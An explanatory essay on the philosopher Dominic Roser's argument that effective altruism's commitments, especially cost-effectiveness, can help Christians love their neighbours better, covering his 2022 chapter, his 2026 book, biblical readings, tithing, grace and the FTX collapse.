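# Dominic Roser's Christian case for effective altruism

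## Who is Dominic Roser, and whom is he trying to persuade?

Dominic Roser is a political philosopher and economist at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. A Christian himself, he argues that most of what effective altruism teaches would help Christians love their neighbours better. Effective altruism (EA) is the project and movement of using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then doing it. Roser makes his case most fully in "Effective Altruism as Egyptian Gold for Christians", a chapter in *Effective Altruism and Religion*, the 2022 essay collection he edited with Riedener and Huppenbauer. He also wrote a popular book with David Zhang and J. D. Bauman, *All the Lives You Can Change*, published in April 2026.

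The University of Fribourg's staff page *Dominic Roser* lists him as a senior lecturer at its Interdisciplinary Institute of Ethics and Human Rights. He works on climate change, risk, human rights, global justice (what people in rich and poor countries owe one another) and intergenerational justice (what the living owe to those not yet born). The talks listed in the university's *Workshops / Tagungen und öffentliche Vorträge* include "A Council for the Voiceless" and "Orienting Institutions Towards the Long-Term". These subjects are close to EA's concerns, and he came to them as an economist and philosopher, not as a theologian. He quotes the Bible constantly when he writes about EA, but much of his case rests on arguments about consequences, motives and evidence.

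Roser came to effective altruism (EA) through his concern about poverty. In his testimony *Dominic's Story*, he recalls moving at age eight from a Swiss mountain town to a rundown part of Philadelphia, where he saw adults eating out of trash cans. Fighting poverty later became one of his three life goals, and EA appealed to him when he asked how he could possibly achieve it. He has taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate at least 10 percent of one's income.

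The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord co-founded EA, and the older philosopher Peter Singer is its father figure. MacAskill divides the project into two parts: working out how to do the most good with given resources, and acting on the answer. In practice, effective altruists give money, choose careers and fund research with that aim. Calvin Baker, who writes on Buddhism in the 2022 volume, lists their main causes as global health and poverty, animal welfare (especially factory farming), the long-term future of humanity, and research into which priorities matter most.

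Few people involved in effective altruism are religious. Roser opens his chapter by citing the 2019 EA Survey, in which 86 percent called themselves atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Rethink Charity collected 2,513 valid responses for that survey. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss put the share at 79.81 percent for the 2022 survey, which 3,567 people completed. They report no significant change since 2019, though the two figures are six points apart. The 2024 survey left the question out, so the 2022 figure is the latest. The respondents are volunteers, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the whole movement.

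Roser's case needs making largely because most of EA's members are secular. Religious people have run much of the world's charity for centuries, and a Christian may well wonder what EA could teach them about it. Lara Buchak, a Christian and a philosopher at Princeton, wrote the foreword to the volume. She first assumed that EA was a Christian movement, because its followers seemed to be acting on Jesus's advice to the rich man to sell his possessions and give to the poor, but then found that many Christians distrusted it. Some worried that counting lives saved per dollar leaves no room to love a person as an individual. Others disliked the talk of colonising planets and extending life indefinitely, which they saw as a search for salvation in human progress.

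### Effective altruism in seven commitments

Roser needs a description of EA that a Christian can take apart and examine piece by piece. In his chapter he offers seven commitments that effective altruists typically hold:

1. Altruism: they devote a significant amount of their resources to benefiting others.
2. Consequentialism: their altruism concentrates on outcomes, more than on good intentions, virtues or respect for rights.
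3. Welfarism: among outcomes, they look chiefly at how well individuals' lives go, including such blunt matters as physical and mental health.
4. Impartiality: nobody counts for more or less merely because of sex, place, time of birth or species.
5. Effectiveness: they try to get as much good as possible out of each unit of resources.
6. Truthseeking: they work hard at forming accurate beliefs, above all about how much good a given use of resources will do.
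7. Rationalism: they form those beliefs with empirical evidence, science, numbers, forecasting and an awareness of cognitive biases, not with intuition or conventional wisdom.

Roser often uses "consequentialism" and "welfarism" loosely, to mean a strong focus on outcomes and a strong focus on welfare. To most philosophers, consequentialism is the stricter view that only outcomes determine what is right, and welfarism is the view that outcomes are good or bad only through how well individuals' lives go. A Christian who rejects these strict doctrines may still accept the looser emphasis. Roser uses "effectiveness" to mean what economists call cost-effectiveness, and he grants that their term is more accurate. He borrows "rationalism" from the rationalist community, a circle of people interested in better reasoning, not from the philosophical school that opposed empiricism.

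He then connects the seven in three steps. Effective altruists want to help others, and their concern is impartial and focused on welfare and results. Because they care about results, they should care about effectiveness. They should therefore find out carefully which efforts produce the best results, and rationalist methods are the best way to do so.

If someone has a thousand francs to spend on the sick and cares mainly about whether they recover, she has a reason to ask which use of the money would help the most people recover. She can't answer that from her feelings about the charities, so she has a reason to look at trials and costs.

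The reasoning also works by degrees, which suits Roser's view that none of the commitments need be pure or maximal. A person who gives results only some weight, alongside duties and rights, still has some reason to care about effectiveness. The last step is a little different because it depends on the factual claim that evidence and numbers are a better guide to the truth about charity than experience or intuition, which someone could dispute while accepting all the earlier steps.

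Unlike MacAskill, Roser includes altruism in his definition of effective altruism. MacAskill's definition describes how to use whatever resources one has set aside for doing good, without requiring anyone to set aside much. Roser finds it contrived to leave altruism out of a movement with that name. He points out that altruism motivates most effective altruists, and that practices such as the giving pledge make little sense without it. It is also the most natural explanation of why anyone would bother with the other six commitments.

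Roser argues that EA adds something new, even though charities, scientists and philosophers have long held versions of these views. It takes the commitments further than others do, for instance by stressing that the best ways of helping are often orders of magnitude better than average ones. It also draws out neglected implications, such as the need to compare whole problem areas and to count people in the far future equally with people alive now. And it has brought this combination of views to donors, activists and voters who had not met it before.

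Roser thinks a movement twice as radical as the general public about these commitments would already be worth having. One ten times as radical would be interesting too, but the two might not fit comfortably into a single movement. He suspects that quite a few Christians belong nearer the moderate end, and his weaker definitions fit them best.

### The gold of the Egyptians

The title of Roser's chapter comes from Exodus. When the Israelites fled Egypt, they took silver and gold from the Egyptians, and later had gold for building their sanctuary. Augustine of Hippo, the North African theologian who died in 430, used the episode to argue that Christians should take whatever pagan authors say that is true and fits the faith, and put it to better use. The Egyptians also had idols and heavy burdens, which the Israelites rightly rejected.

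Roser talks of humbly accepting insights from outside, a milder tone than that of Augustine, who regarded the pagans as unjust possessors of what they knew. Alongside the image of the Israelites taking Egyptian gold, Roser cites the story of Balaam, a prophet from outside Israel, and the philosopher Merold Westphal, who thinks Christians can learn from atheist critics such as Marx, Freud and Nietzsche. He also quotes Paul's advice to test prophecies and hold on to what is good. The image suits someone who means to borrow selectively. Roser could also have used its less comfortable side, since the Israelites melted gold down to make a calf.

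Roser asks whether each of the seven commitments helps Christians practise their faith better than they now do. Compatibility with Christian doctrine is only the minimum, since a compatible commitment might still do nothing to improve how Christians act. Roser also thinks that several of the seven might move Christians in the right direction from where they are now, even if Christians could never accept them in full.

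This makes his task much easier. He only has to show that ordinary Christian practice falls short of the Christian ideal in ways that EA would correct, not that the Christian and EA ideals coincide, which he does not believe. His claim is partly about how Christians behave, and it could hold for some commitments but not others. On altruism, for example, Roser admits that EA "preaches to the converted".

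### From a workshop in Fribourg to a talk in Bern

Roser first took the question to fellow academics, at a workshop he organised with Markus Huppenbauer of the University of Zurich in Fribourg on 2–4 September 2019. In the announcement, the University of Fribourg's *Religious Perspectives on Effective Altruism*, they called the workshop the first of its kind and asked what religious views could learn from EA and what they should resist.

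Huppenbauer was not convinced by EA, and Roser and the philosopher Stefan Riedener write that they sometimes disagreed with him profoundly about its promise. They finished the volume after he died unexpectedly the following summer, and included a translated transcript of his workshop talk. In it, he worried that people for whom improving the world is such a dominant concern could become "morality machines" and miss the meaning of life.

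All the chapters except Baker's began at the workshop. The book opens with assessments of EA from Buddhism, Christianity and Orthodox Judaism. The next four chapters take up narrower questions, such as what kind of love is involved and who counts as a neighbour, and the last three deal with human extinction, sainthood and donating. Roser and Riedener had found no more than a handful of academic articles on EA and faith, and they wanted to start a discussion. Their online article *Effective Altruism and Religion* (September 2022) brought a revised version of their introduction to a wider readership.

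His second audience is Christians who are already interested in effective altruism. Effective Altruism for Christians (EACH), an international community, grew out of a Facebook group, and Roser's chapter thanks its members for many years of discussion. The group had 570 members at the end of 2019, according to *An update on the make-up of the EA for Christians community* (Bauman 2019). Of those who answered a survey, 88 percent were Christian, and the Church of England was the largest single affiliation. In an earlier EACH survey, *How large is the community of Christians involved in effective altruism?*, 12 percent of respondents were in Switzerland, behind only Britain and the United States. But about thirty Christians answered the question on church affiliation, so the Swiss share is probably a handful of people. Roser adapted part of his chapter for this community in the blog post *Control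 or surrender*.

The 2026 book is aimed at Christians who have never heard of effective altruism. EACH's *Results of a survey of 400 Christians on charity, altruism and EA* describes a 35-question survey of practising Christians in the United States and Britain, conducted partly to inform a book project. According to *All The Lives You Can Change*, the book's page on the Christians for Impact site, Roser's co-authors include Zhang, who co-founded the Centre for British Progress and has worked in Westminster policy for a decade, and Bauman, who leads EACH. Bauman also directs Christians for Impact, which encourages Christians to work on the world's most urgent problems, and Roser sits on its board.

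The three authors aim to translate EA into Christian moral language for people who want to do good but have had little contact with tools for doing it well. They also test EA against Scripture, prayer and the belief that God is at work in history. Their model is MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction to EA.

The book follows the decisions a reader has to make more closely than the 2022 chapter, which proceeds commitment by commitment. It begins with who counts as a neighbour and why giving better can matter more than giving more. It then discusses how to choose causes, comparing them by importance (how big a problem is), tractability (how far effort can solve it) and neglectedness (how few people are working on it). The next chapters cover evidence and the psychological obstacles to doing good. The last three cover money, careers, and influence, which includes politics and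 evangelism as well as advocacy. Many of the chapter titles use biblical phrases, such as "For Such a Time as This", from the book of Esther, for the chapter on careers.

In 2026 Roser also spoke to effective altruists about religion, in a talk that ten people attended. According to EA Bern's announcement, *Dominic Roser: EA & religion*, the talk would cover the "surprisingly effective altruist" message of the parable of the Good Samaritan, whether EA is itself a religion, and whether that would be a problem.

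Roser has written less for German-speaking churchgoers. The German-language work listed in Philosophie.ch's *Dominic Roser (roser-d)* is a 2019 article on the climate crisis rather than EA, and Bauman has said only that the authors "may translate" the book into German if the publisher agrees.

One Swiss church had looked at effective altruism before Roser's workshop. Daniel Inäbnit (2017) wrote about it as secretary of the Bernese Reformed church in *Helfen mit Herz und Verstand* ("Helping with Heart and Mind"), without mentioning Roser. He thought Christians should welcome effective altruists' commitment, since active love of neighbour belongs to the nature of the church. But the movement struck him as calculating and unpolitical, and he feared it could end up weighing human lives against one another. He still saw a future for it, and added that his own church had to consider how the money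 entrusted to it could best serve as many people as possible.

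## Why does he think Christians should care about results and cost-effectiveness?

Roser calls effectiveness "by far the biggest reason why EA is relevant to Christians". Loving one's neighbours means, in large part, promoting their welfare, and people can do more of that by putting in more effort or by achieving more with the same effort. In his 2022 chapter, Roser reckons that people can typically increase their effort by a factor of two or three, but can sometimes increase what that effort achieves by a factor of ten, a hundred or even more.

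Suppose a donor gives 600 francs a year to a charity that cures one patient for every 200 francs, so her gift cures three people. If she doubles her gift, it cures six. If she instead moves the 600 francs to a charity that cures the same disease for 20 francs a patient, her gift cures thirty. If she does both, it cures sixty. A donor who already supports the cheaper charity can cure more people only by giving more.

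To show how much charities differ, Roser cites a 2020 study by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, which measured what people believe about charities, not what the charities achieve. The researchers asked 45 experts, in fields such as health economics and charity evaluation, to compare how many lives per dollar are saved by the best charity for the world's poorest people and by an average one. The median expert thought the best was 100 times as cost-effective. Ordinary Americans and people on the Oxford campus typically guessed between 1.5 and 2 times. Roser's figure of 100 is therefore expert opinion about one kind of charity, and a quarter of the experts answered 14 or less. But switching to a charity 14 times as cost-effective would still increase the good a donor does by far more than most donors could by giving more.

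The Happier Lives Institute has tried to measure the differences directly. *The best charities to donate to* (2025) compares charities by the happiness they create per dollar. One passage puts the institute's top five at about 131 times as cost-effective as typical British charities, and another puts them at about 1,000 times, so the exact ratio deserves little trust. The institute also asks for donations to its own research, and large ratios help its case. In its poll of 1,999 Americans, the median guess at the difference was three times.

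Roser thinks people who reject consequentialism should care about these differences too. In an EA Forum comment, he argues that increasing welfare matters in any sensible moral view, and that utilitarianism is the view that nothing else matters. In the chapter, he adds that passing up large benefits that would take no extra effort is wasteful and shows a lack of compassion.

The charge of lacking compassion seems too harsh for most donors. Someone who believes that the best charity is only twice as good as the average is wrong about the facts, but may be as compassionate as anyone. The charge better fits a donor who has heard how much charities differ and doesn't care.

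His argument from rights is stronger. If people need the benefits for their rights to be fulfilled, a donor who forgoes those benefits may be failing in a duty. Some philosophers object that rights limit what we may do and are not a quantity to be maximised. Roser answers that humanity will leave many rights unfulfilled in any case and should at least keep the shortfall as small as possible.

Roser finds it "a real pity" that critics hear the word "effectiveness" and start arguing about utilitarianism. Juicy Ecumenism's *Christianity Versus Effective Altruism* (2023), for example, describes EA as "a fundamentally utilitarian outlook". Roser points out that even Peter Singer's early argument that we have demanding duties to the poor relied on widely held intuitions and did not need utilitarianism.

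### Effectiveness in the Bible

The Bible contains little about effectiveness, which is odd if effectiveness matters so much to love. Roser explains this by arguing that effectiveness is a practical insight whose importance depends on circumstances. For most of history, people knew little about distant needs and could do little to meet them, so they gained little by comparing ways of helping. Science, technology and better data have changed that within a few decades. In *Announcing All the Lives You Can Change*, Bauman makes a similar point about the 2026 book, which presents EA as "often a necessary tool" for loving one's neighbour in a globalised world.

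Roser offers two "proof texts" (the quotation marks are his). One is the parable of the shrewd manager (Luke 16), in which a manager about to lose his job reduces what people owe his master so that they will take him in. Roser admits the parable is hard to interpret, but he takes it to mean that the faithful should pursue good ends as shrewdly as bad people pursue bad ones.

The other text is the parable of the talents, in which a master rebukes the servant who kept his money safe and earned nothing with it. Roser prefers Luke's version (Luke 19), where each servant starts with the same sum, but the two good servants earn different returns and the more successful one receives more praise and responsibility. In Matthew's version, the servants start with different sums, and the two good servants both double theirs.

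Neither parable is about charity, and Roser doesn't rely much on them. He relies more on the indirect argument that love of neighbour makes effectiveness a key moral imperative when differences in effectiveness are as large and detectable as they are today.

The example of Jesus is harder to fit in. Alex Rattee, in *Was Jesus an Effective Altruist?*, notes that Jesus spent much of his time doing good but, at first glance, did not try to do it as effectively as possible, so Christians might conclude that they needn't either. Rattee thinks they should be wary of that argument. Roser's historical explanation accounts for the disciples well enough, but it is less helpful for Jesus because Christians don't usually think he lacked data.

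Other Christians have repeatedly raised two passages with Roser as counterexamples. In one, a woman pours an alabaster jar of expensive perfume over Jesus, and the disciples complain that it could have been sold to help the poor. Jesus defends her. Roser observes that the disciples evidently expected Jesus to agree with them, which suggests that he usually did. Jesus also tells them that they can help the poor whenever they want. Roser therefore reads the rebuke as applying to an exceptional occasion. Josh Richards, in *Four Tensions for Christianity and EA*, thinks Christians have abused the story to excuse privilege and wasteful spending as well as ineffective giving.

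In the other passage, a shepherd leaves ninety-nine sheep to look for one that is lost. Roser thinks this supports counting, because even when ninety-nine are safe, the hundredth matters too, and a hundred is better than ninety-nine. His reading depends on the ninety-nine being safe, but in Luke the shepherd leaves them in open country. Still, the parable can hardly mean that the ninety-nine don't matter, though it isn't about choosing between saving one and saving many, which is the choice donors face.

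### Measuring welfare without losing sight of people

Comparing charities requires a measure, and the usual ones are crude. One is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. A treatment that gives someone ten more years at 0.7 of full health adds seven QALYs.

Roser defends measures such as QALYs as proxies. QALYs roughly track health, health roughly tracks welfare, and welfare roughly tracks the good in general, because people who aren't ill or hungry can better learn, stand up for their rights and look after their relationships. A number also makes it possible to hold people to account for what their efforts achieved. He compares someone using a crude measure to a pilot in fog with faulty instruments, for whom limited vision is better than none.

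He knows that measures can mislead. For example, they can draw donors to work with vividly visible results. They can also favor short-term solutions, because future generations can't hold anyone to account. He also thinks overly spiritual Christians need reminding of food and health, which the Bible discusses a good deal.

Roser defends careful reasoning similarly. Jesus tells his followers to love God with heart, soul and mind, and then to love their neighbours as themselves. Roser notes that the Hebrew mindset placed thinking and planning in the heart, and that Jesus added "mind" to the Old Testament wording. EA values reason for what it achieves, which should reassure Christians who fear that EA idolises science. Roser thinks effective altruists would not object in principle to astrology-based counselling if it provably helped people through crises. Christians have further sources of truth,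 such as the Holy Spirit and the teaching of the church, but he thinks this makes a negligible practical difference for most questions effective altruists ask. He would be glad if Christians trusted science as much for their neighbour's welfare as they do for their own health.

None of this fully answers a fear Buchak had heard from other Christians, that EA "reduces humanity to a mass to be weighed and measured". She later praised the 2026 book as "both inspiring and practical", according to Christians for Impact. A *Book Review* of the book by an effective altruist who isn't a Christian quotes the three authors' reply that in God's eyes a million deaths are "not a statistic, but a million tragedies". For the 513,434th victim, they write, it makes all the difference whether those with the power to prevent deaths try to save many or only a few.

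This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that counting people means not caring about them. But the Christians whom Buchak describes also believed that an individual deserves attention "regardless of the cost of helping him", which does conflict with cost-effectiveness. With a fixed budget, the person who is expensive to help will often go without so that several others can be helped. The three authors can truthfully reply that each of those others is an individual too, but that won't comfort the person left out.

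Robert MacSwain, another contributor to the 2022 volume, illustrates the objection with L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without cognitive disabilities live together. A carer there may spend an afternoon helping someone with a puzzle. MacSwain argues that Singer's secular version of EA can't commend such a life, because the carer could do much more good elsewhere. He thinks saints do what God uniquely calls them to do, and that this may include roles with little measurable impact. He had used L'Arche's founder, Jean Vanier, as an example of a saint, but a 2020 report then found that Vanier had engaged in manipulative sexual relationships with at least six women. In a footnote, MacSwain points instead to the carers and residents. *Christianity, EA, and the problem of vocation* presents a Catholic version of the objection, in which the decision to marry or enter a religious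 order organises a person's whole life.

*Book Review*, published in *Faith & Economics*, replies that several of the contributors' criticisms in the 2022 volume apply to EA as a complete ethical system and the only way to do good, which is not how Roser presents it. A calling to L'Arche is a reason to live there, but it doesn't help a donor choose between two malaria charities. QALYs are a harder problem for him. They give less weight to a year lived with a disability, so they would undervalue extending the lives of the people L'Arche serves. A Christian who uses QALYs as a proxy would have to correct for that.

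### Three temptations of living by rules

Roser also wants Christians to give consequences more weight relative to rules. He argues that deontology, the view that duties, rights and rules matter in themselves, tempts people in three ways, though he doesn't try to refute it.

Following clear rules makes it easy to be sure that one has done nothing wrong. Taking responsibility for every way in which one's choices affect others is open-ended and much harder to bear. Jesus scolds the Pharisees for giving God a tenth of their mint and rue while neglecting justice, and the prophet Micah contrasts burnt offerings with justice and kindness.

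Deontology can also make morality less demanding. It leaves room for supererogation, meaning good acts that go beyond duty, and people can set the bar for duty conveniently low. It also draws many fine distinctions, such as that between duties to help and duties not to harm, which people can use to disguise selfish motives. Roser concedes that deontology is sometimes the more demanding view, since it may require us to respect a right even when that means a great sacrifice. But he thinks people are usually tempted to use it to demand less of themselves, and he cites the Sermon on the Mount, where Jesus tells people who are satisfied with not having murdered anyone that anger will also be judged.

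The last temptation is vengefulness. Consequentialists think punishment is worthwhile only if it improves the future. Christians have a different reason for restraint, which is that dealing with wrongdoing is God's business, but Roser thinks the consequentialist attitude could help them practice that restraint. He adds that much political action seems designed to confront wrongdoers rather than serve their victims.

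A theory isn't false just because people misuse it, and Roser claims only that rules risk crowding out results. But consequentialism has temptations too. Someone who is allowed to break a rule whenever the results justify it has a motive to predict good results. Roser warns that virtue ethics, which centres on character, can make people self-absorbed, but he doesn't list similar dangers for consequentialism.

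### High stakes and broken rules

Roser's other argument for attending to consequences, which does not depend on human weakness, is that technology, wealth and data have greatly raised the stakes of ordinary people's decisions. Most sensible deontologists accept that a rule can give way when enough is at stake. Someone who thinks lying is wrong unless it would save a life will almost never be justified in lying if she rarely has the chance to save one. Because the stakes are now higher, Roser argues, we should expect consequences to override rules "much more often than in the past", even if our moral theory stays the same.

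Roser finds precedents for rule-breaking in the Bible. David ate consecrated bread reserved for priests, and Jesus cites the episode with approval. In Exodus, the Egyptian king orders the midwives to kill newborn Hebrew boys. They let the boys live and lie to him about it, and God rewards them. Roser therefore objects to MacAskill and Theron Pummer's definition, which says that effective altruists try to do the most good "without violating constraints". He argues that this rules out all the interesting cases unless the constraints already contain their exceptions.

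However, the argument has a gap. Higher stakes make helping more important, but they justify breaking a rule only when there is no other way to help. A donor who can now save a child's life through a malaria charity doesn't need to lie to anyone. The same technology and wealth also increase the harm that a rule-breaker can do. And the biblical cases are easy to justify because the benefit was immediate and fairly certain, and no innocent person was harmed.

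In their introduction to the 2022 volume, Roser and Riedener named Sam Bankman-Fried as a sign of EA's influence, a man who "became wealthy precisely in order to promote effective altruist aims". His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill wrote that its leaders had more likely than not used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and that many thousands of people had probably lost savings. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

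Bankman-Fried was unusually willing to gamble for large stakes. *What Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall means for effective altruism* (2022) recalls an interview in which the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the number of worlds and a 49 percent chance of destroying them all. The bet gains 2 percent on average, but anyone who takes it ten times in a row has about one chance in 800 of having any world left. Bankman-Fried hesitated over it. The article also reports that Dustin Moskovitz, one of EA's largest funders, said EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a rationalisation for it.

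Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction shows how dangerous it is to tell people that high stakes now override rules more often without telling them when. Roser admits that deontologists struggle to spell out the conditions, and he doesn't supply any. People who handle enormous sums for a good cause will tend to believe that their own case qualifies, and when they are wrong the damage is enormous too. So higher stakes may also be a reason to hold more firmly to rules against lying and stealing. The conviction doesn't refute Roser's view that high stakes can override rules, since hardly any deontologist would think that a plan to give money away justified taking customers' deposits, and the fraud had terrible consequences anyway. Nor does it prove that Bankman-Fried acted for moral reasons.

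Roser seems not to have commented publicly on the Bankman-Fried case, though he has posted on the EA Forum about Elon Musk, degrowth and website blockers. Many of the Christians he hopes to persuade will have heard of the case. Christianity Today's *What Silicon Valley's New Ethical Thinking Gets Right—and Wrong* (2024) introduced readers to effective altruism through Bankman-Fried and called his name "inextricably connected" to it.

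### Do Christians err in one direction?

Most of Roser's chapter relies on the claim that Christians err in one direction from their own ideal and that EA helps correct this. The argument works only if Christians do err in that direction and EA doesn't make them overcorrect.

Roser's evidence for the lean is mostly scripture and reflection on human motives. Jesus's rebukes to the Pharisees are weak evidence of how churchgoers decide what to do today. There is better evidence about donors in general. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020), in *The many obstacles to effective giving*, found that people give ineffectively both because they don't know how to do better and because they aren't motivated to. Their participants held misconceptions about disaster relief, overhead costs, splitting donations and the merits of local and foreign charities.

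The other 2020 study, the one that Roser cites, asked people to split an imaginary 100 dollars between two charities. When the researchers told them that one charity was 1.5 times as effective as the other, 38 percent gave the whole sum to the more effective one. When they said it was 100 times as effective, 56 percent did. Information helps, but even then 44 percent gave part of the money to the far weaker charity.

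Neither study was about Christians, but Christians would have to be very unusual donors to escape these mistakes. So Roser is probably right that they could do much more good with what they give. The evidence that they follow rules too rigidly is much weaker, because misjudging overheads or liking to split gifts isn't a sign of rigid rule-following. The reviewers in *Faith & Economics* endorse Roser's overall verdict, but their opinion isn't independent, since Christ and Counterfactuals, which publishes EACH's newsletter, calls the review "our book review".

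Whether Roser's call to be "more consequentialist" goes too far depends on the audience. A congregation that has never compared two charities can give effectiveness much more weight before it risks overcorrecting. Some Christians already in EA may need reminding of rules more than of results, since 70 percent of effective altruists identify with utilitarianism, according to a 2019 survey figure that Roser quotes. Yet at the end of his chapter, in a book published the year FTX collapsed, he recommends the call to secular and Christian effective altruists alike, as a corrective to their natural tendencies.

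## How much does he ask Christians to give, to whom, and for which causes?

Roser names no percentage that every Christian owes. Many Christians use the tithe, a tenth of their income, as a benchmark, and the Giving What We Can pledge uses the same figure. In *Should I Tithe?* (2017), a blog post for EACH, Roser denies that giving a tenth is a duty. He also denies that Christians may stop at a tenth, or that the whole sum should go to their church.

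Roser starts from Paul's teaching that Christians are no longer under the Old Testament law. The New Testament writers urge people to give because others are in need, or out of fairness and thankfulness, and hardly mention tithing. Jesus did say the Pharisees were right to tithe their herbs when he rebuked them, but Roser thinks tithing wasn't the point of the rebuke.

Even someone who accepts Old Testament law would have to give more than 10 percent. Jewish scholars commonly count three tithes. The first supported the priests and Levites, households ate the second at a feast in Jerusalem, and the third went to the poor and the Levites. The second and third fell in different years, so a farmer set aside about 20 percent of certain produce each year, besides first fruits and whatever the poor gleaned from his fields. Since much of this never went to the priests, Roser sees no biblical rule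 that a Christian's whole tithe should go to a church. He wants Christians to support their churches, but not by giving less to the poor.

In several New Testament passages, the standard for giving is much higher than a tenth. Zacchaeus, a rich tax collector, gives away half his possessions, and Jesus tells another rich man to sell everything. The first Christians in Jerusalem hold their goods in common, and Paul praises believers who gave beyond their means. Roser mentions 70 percent of income as the kind of share effective altruists might consider.

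Roser still values the tithe as a "fantastic life-hack". Tithing made giving a routine for him as a student, and in *Dominic's Story* he calls the pledge "a nice trick" for getting at least something done. In the 2022 chapter, he notes that only a minority of believers give 10 percent, though religious people give a larger share of their income than secular people do.

Effective altruists have trouble justifying the same ten percent benchmark. Amy Berg (2024), in *Why Ten Percent?*, observes that they are strict about where money should go but much looser about how much people should give. She thinks some defences of the benchmark may work if the evidence supports them, but finds others flimsy, and concludes that EA should probably demand more. Roser would agree that a tenth is too little for many people, but his own standard is also loose, since he tells readers to give much more if they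 can and lets them decide what they can afford. EACH's research agenda (2024), to which he contributed, still lists how much Christians may keep for themselves as an open question. One answer it mentions comes from John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who thought Christians should cap what they keep.

### Failure and grace

Critics complain that EA leaves no room for fancy meals, gardening or perhaps starting a family. Roser answers two versions of this objection in *Demandingness, Grace, and Excited Altruism* (2018). One is that a morality must be mistaken if it makes almost everyone a serious failure, because most people are plainly decent. Roser replies that Christians don't share this view of people. Paul writes that nobody is righteous, and Jesus prefers a tax collector who begs for mercy to a Pharisee who is sure of his own goodness.

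This reply removes one reason for rejecting a demanding morality, but it doesn't show how demanding morality is. The claim that everybody falls short of God's standard is compatible with a standard of giving 10 percent or 70 percent. The reply also doesn't answer critics who think that gardening and family life are worthwhile in themselves, and that morality should leave room for them even for a saint.

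The other version is that people who try to live up to such demands will end up crushed. Roser agrees that moral failure is depressing, but thinks Christianity has an answer in grace, God's undeserved forgiveness. Christians can be "completely guilty and completely well at the same time", so they can admit how badly they have failed and still have the energy to do better. His own church opens its services by acknowledging shortcomings, and he finds it hard to imagine EA without a place to do that. He also argues on secular grounds that effective altruists have good reason to rest and set realistic targets, because depressed people aren't effective.

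The 2026 book also says that God loves a struggling person in a small town as much as he loves Norman Borlaug, whose work fed billions. It argues that since nobody's worth depends on their impact, Christians can keep their ideals high and rely on grace "to make the gap bearable". That passage stayed with the book's reviewer on the blog Thing of Things, who doesn't believe in God and admits to having no good substitute (*Christians and effective altruism*, 2026).

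Grace probably helps some people face a standard they can't meet. It is less clear whether it makes them give more, because a believer could also take forgiveness as permission to stop at a tenth of their income. Roser answers by citing Luther, who wrote that faith produces a cheerful willingness to serve one's neighbour. That describes how grace ought to work, and Roser offers no evidence that it usually does.

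### Failing to help

Someone who keeps her money hasn't pushed anyone into poverty, and many people think this matters a great deal. Philosophers distinguish negative duties, such as the duty not to harm people, from positive duties to help them, and often treat positive duties as much weaker.

Roser points out that biblical writers mention the two kinds of duty side by side. Proverbs 14:31 condemns oppressing the poor and praises kindness to them. Zacchaeus promises half his possessions to the poor and fourfold repayment to anyone he has cheated. In Jesus's description of the last judgement in Matthew 25, the condemned are people who didn't feed the hungry or visit prisoners. Roser borrows the theologian Charles Camosy's observation that all their sins are omissions. *Book Review All the Lives You Can Change* quotes the medieval theologian Aquinas, who even said that the rich owe the poor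 whatever they have in superabundance.

*A Match Made in Heaven*, an unsigned post on EACH's blog, uses the verses from Proverbs and Luke to argue for a stronger claim, that failing to help is about as bad as harming. Its author imagines someone building a house. Fair-trade materials would cost her an extra £50,000 and spare one worker in a developing country serious damage to his health. If she bought the cheap, harmful materials and donated the £50,000 instead, she would prevent ten people from suffering seriously. She should buy fair trade if harming is much worse than failing to help, but the author thinks it isn't, so she should donate.

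In his chapter, Roser claims only that people neglect positive duties. The verses support that claim, but they don't show that positive duties weigh as much as negative ones. Zacchaeus gives the poor a share of his wealth, but he repays the people he cheated four times over, as if he owed them something special. Roser uses the story in the last part of *Ten Arguments Against Relationship-Constrained Charity* (2017) to show that compassion and justice are separate reasons for giving. The builder who donates has been compassionate to ten strangers, but she still owes the worker for his health.

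### Strangers, friends and fellow believers

Roser finds the ideal of impartiality harder to define than it seems, because even a perfectly impartial person would often treat those close to her differently. Parents know their own children's needs best, and close relationships make life good but may not survive without some favouritism. He therefore asks whether the Bible and other Christian authorities agree with effective altruists about impartiality, and whether people have motives that tempt them to be too partial.

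Roser finds no clear answer to the first question. The strongest evidence for impartiality is the parable of the Good Samaritan. An expert in the law, who already accepts that he must love his neighbour, asks Jesus who his neighbour is. Jesus describes a man whom robbers have left half dead by the road. A priest and a Levite pass by, but a Samaritan, from a people at odds with Jesus's audience, bandages the man and pays for his stay at an inn. Roser argues, in the chapter and in an earlier part of *Ten Arguments*, that the story is about who counts as our neighbour. He thinks it takes for granted the duty to love our neighbour, which many readers see as its message.

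Paul tells the Galatians to do good to everyone, but especially to fellow believers. Roser reads this as a weak priority and finds similar views in later Christian writers. Aquinas granted that people close to givers have some claim on them, but put need first. Wesley treated closeness as a tiebreaker between people whose basic needs were unmet. Even Wesley's rule would be a radical change for most Christians, since they couldn't justify giving relatives anything beyond the basics while strangers still lacked them.

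The wounded man was lying right in front of the Samaritan, so the story is about crossing an ethnic boundary and has little to do with distance. Jakub Synowiec, another contributor to the 2022 volume, extends it to distant people by interpreting a neighbour as anyone we can personally affect, which today includes everyone alive. That extension is reasonable, but it depends on modern facts that Jesus's listeners didn't have in mind.

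In a comment on the EA Forum, Roser called it a "hard question" whether Christians who are partial to people near them in place and time are failing to follow Christ. He thought Christians must "radically expand" their concern, but also that the kind and strength of impartiality that utilitarians recommend was hard to find in the Bible.

His second question matters more to the argument. Roser concludes that almost everyone should assume they are too partial, by the standards of either Christian ethics or utilitarianism, and he gives three reasons. People evolved to be tribal. They also gain from being kind to those nearby, who can return the favour, as Jesus pointed out. And they learned their moral habits in societies that could do little for anyone far away.

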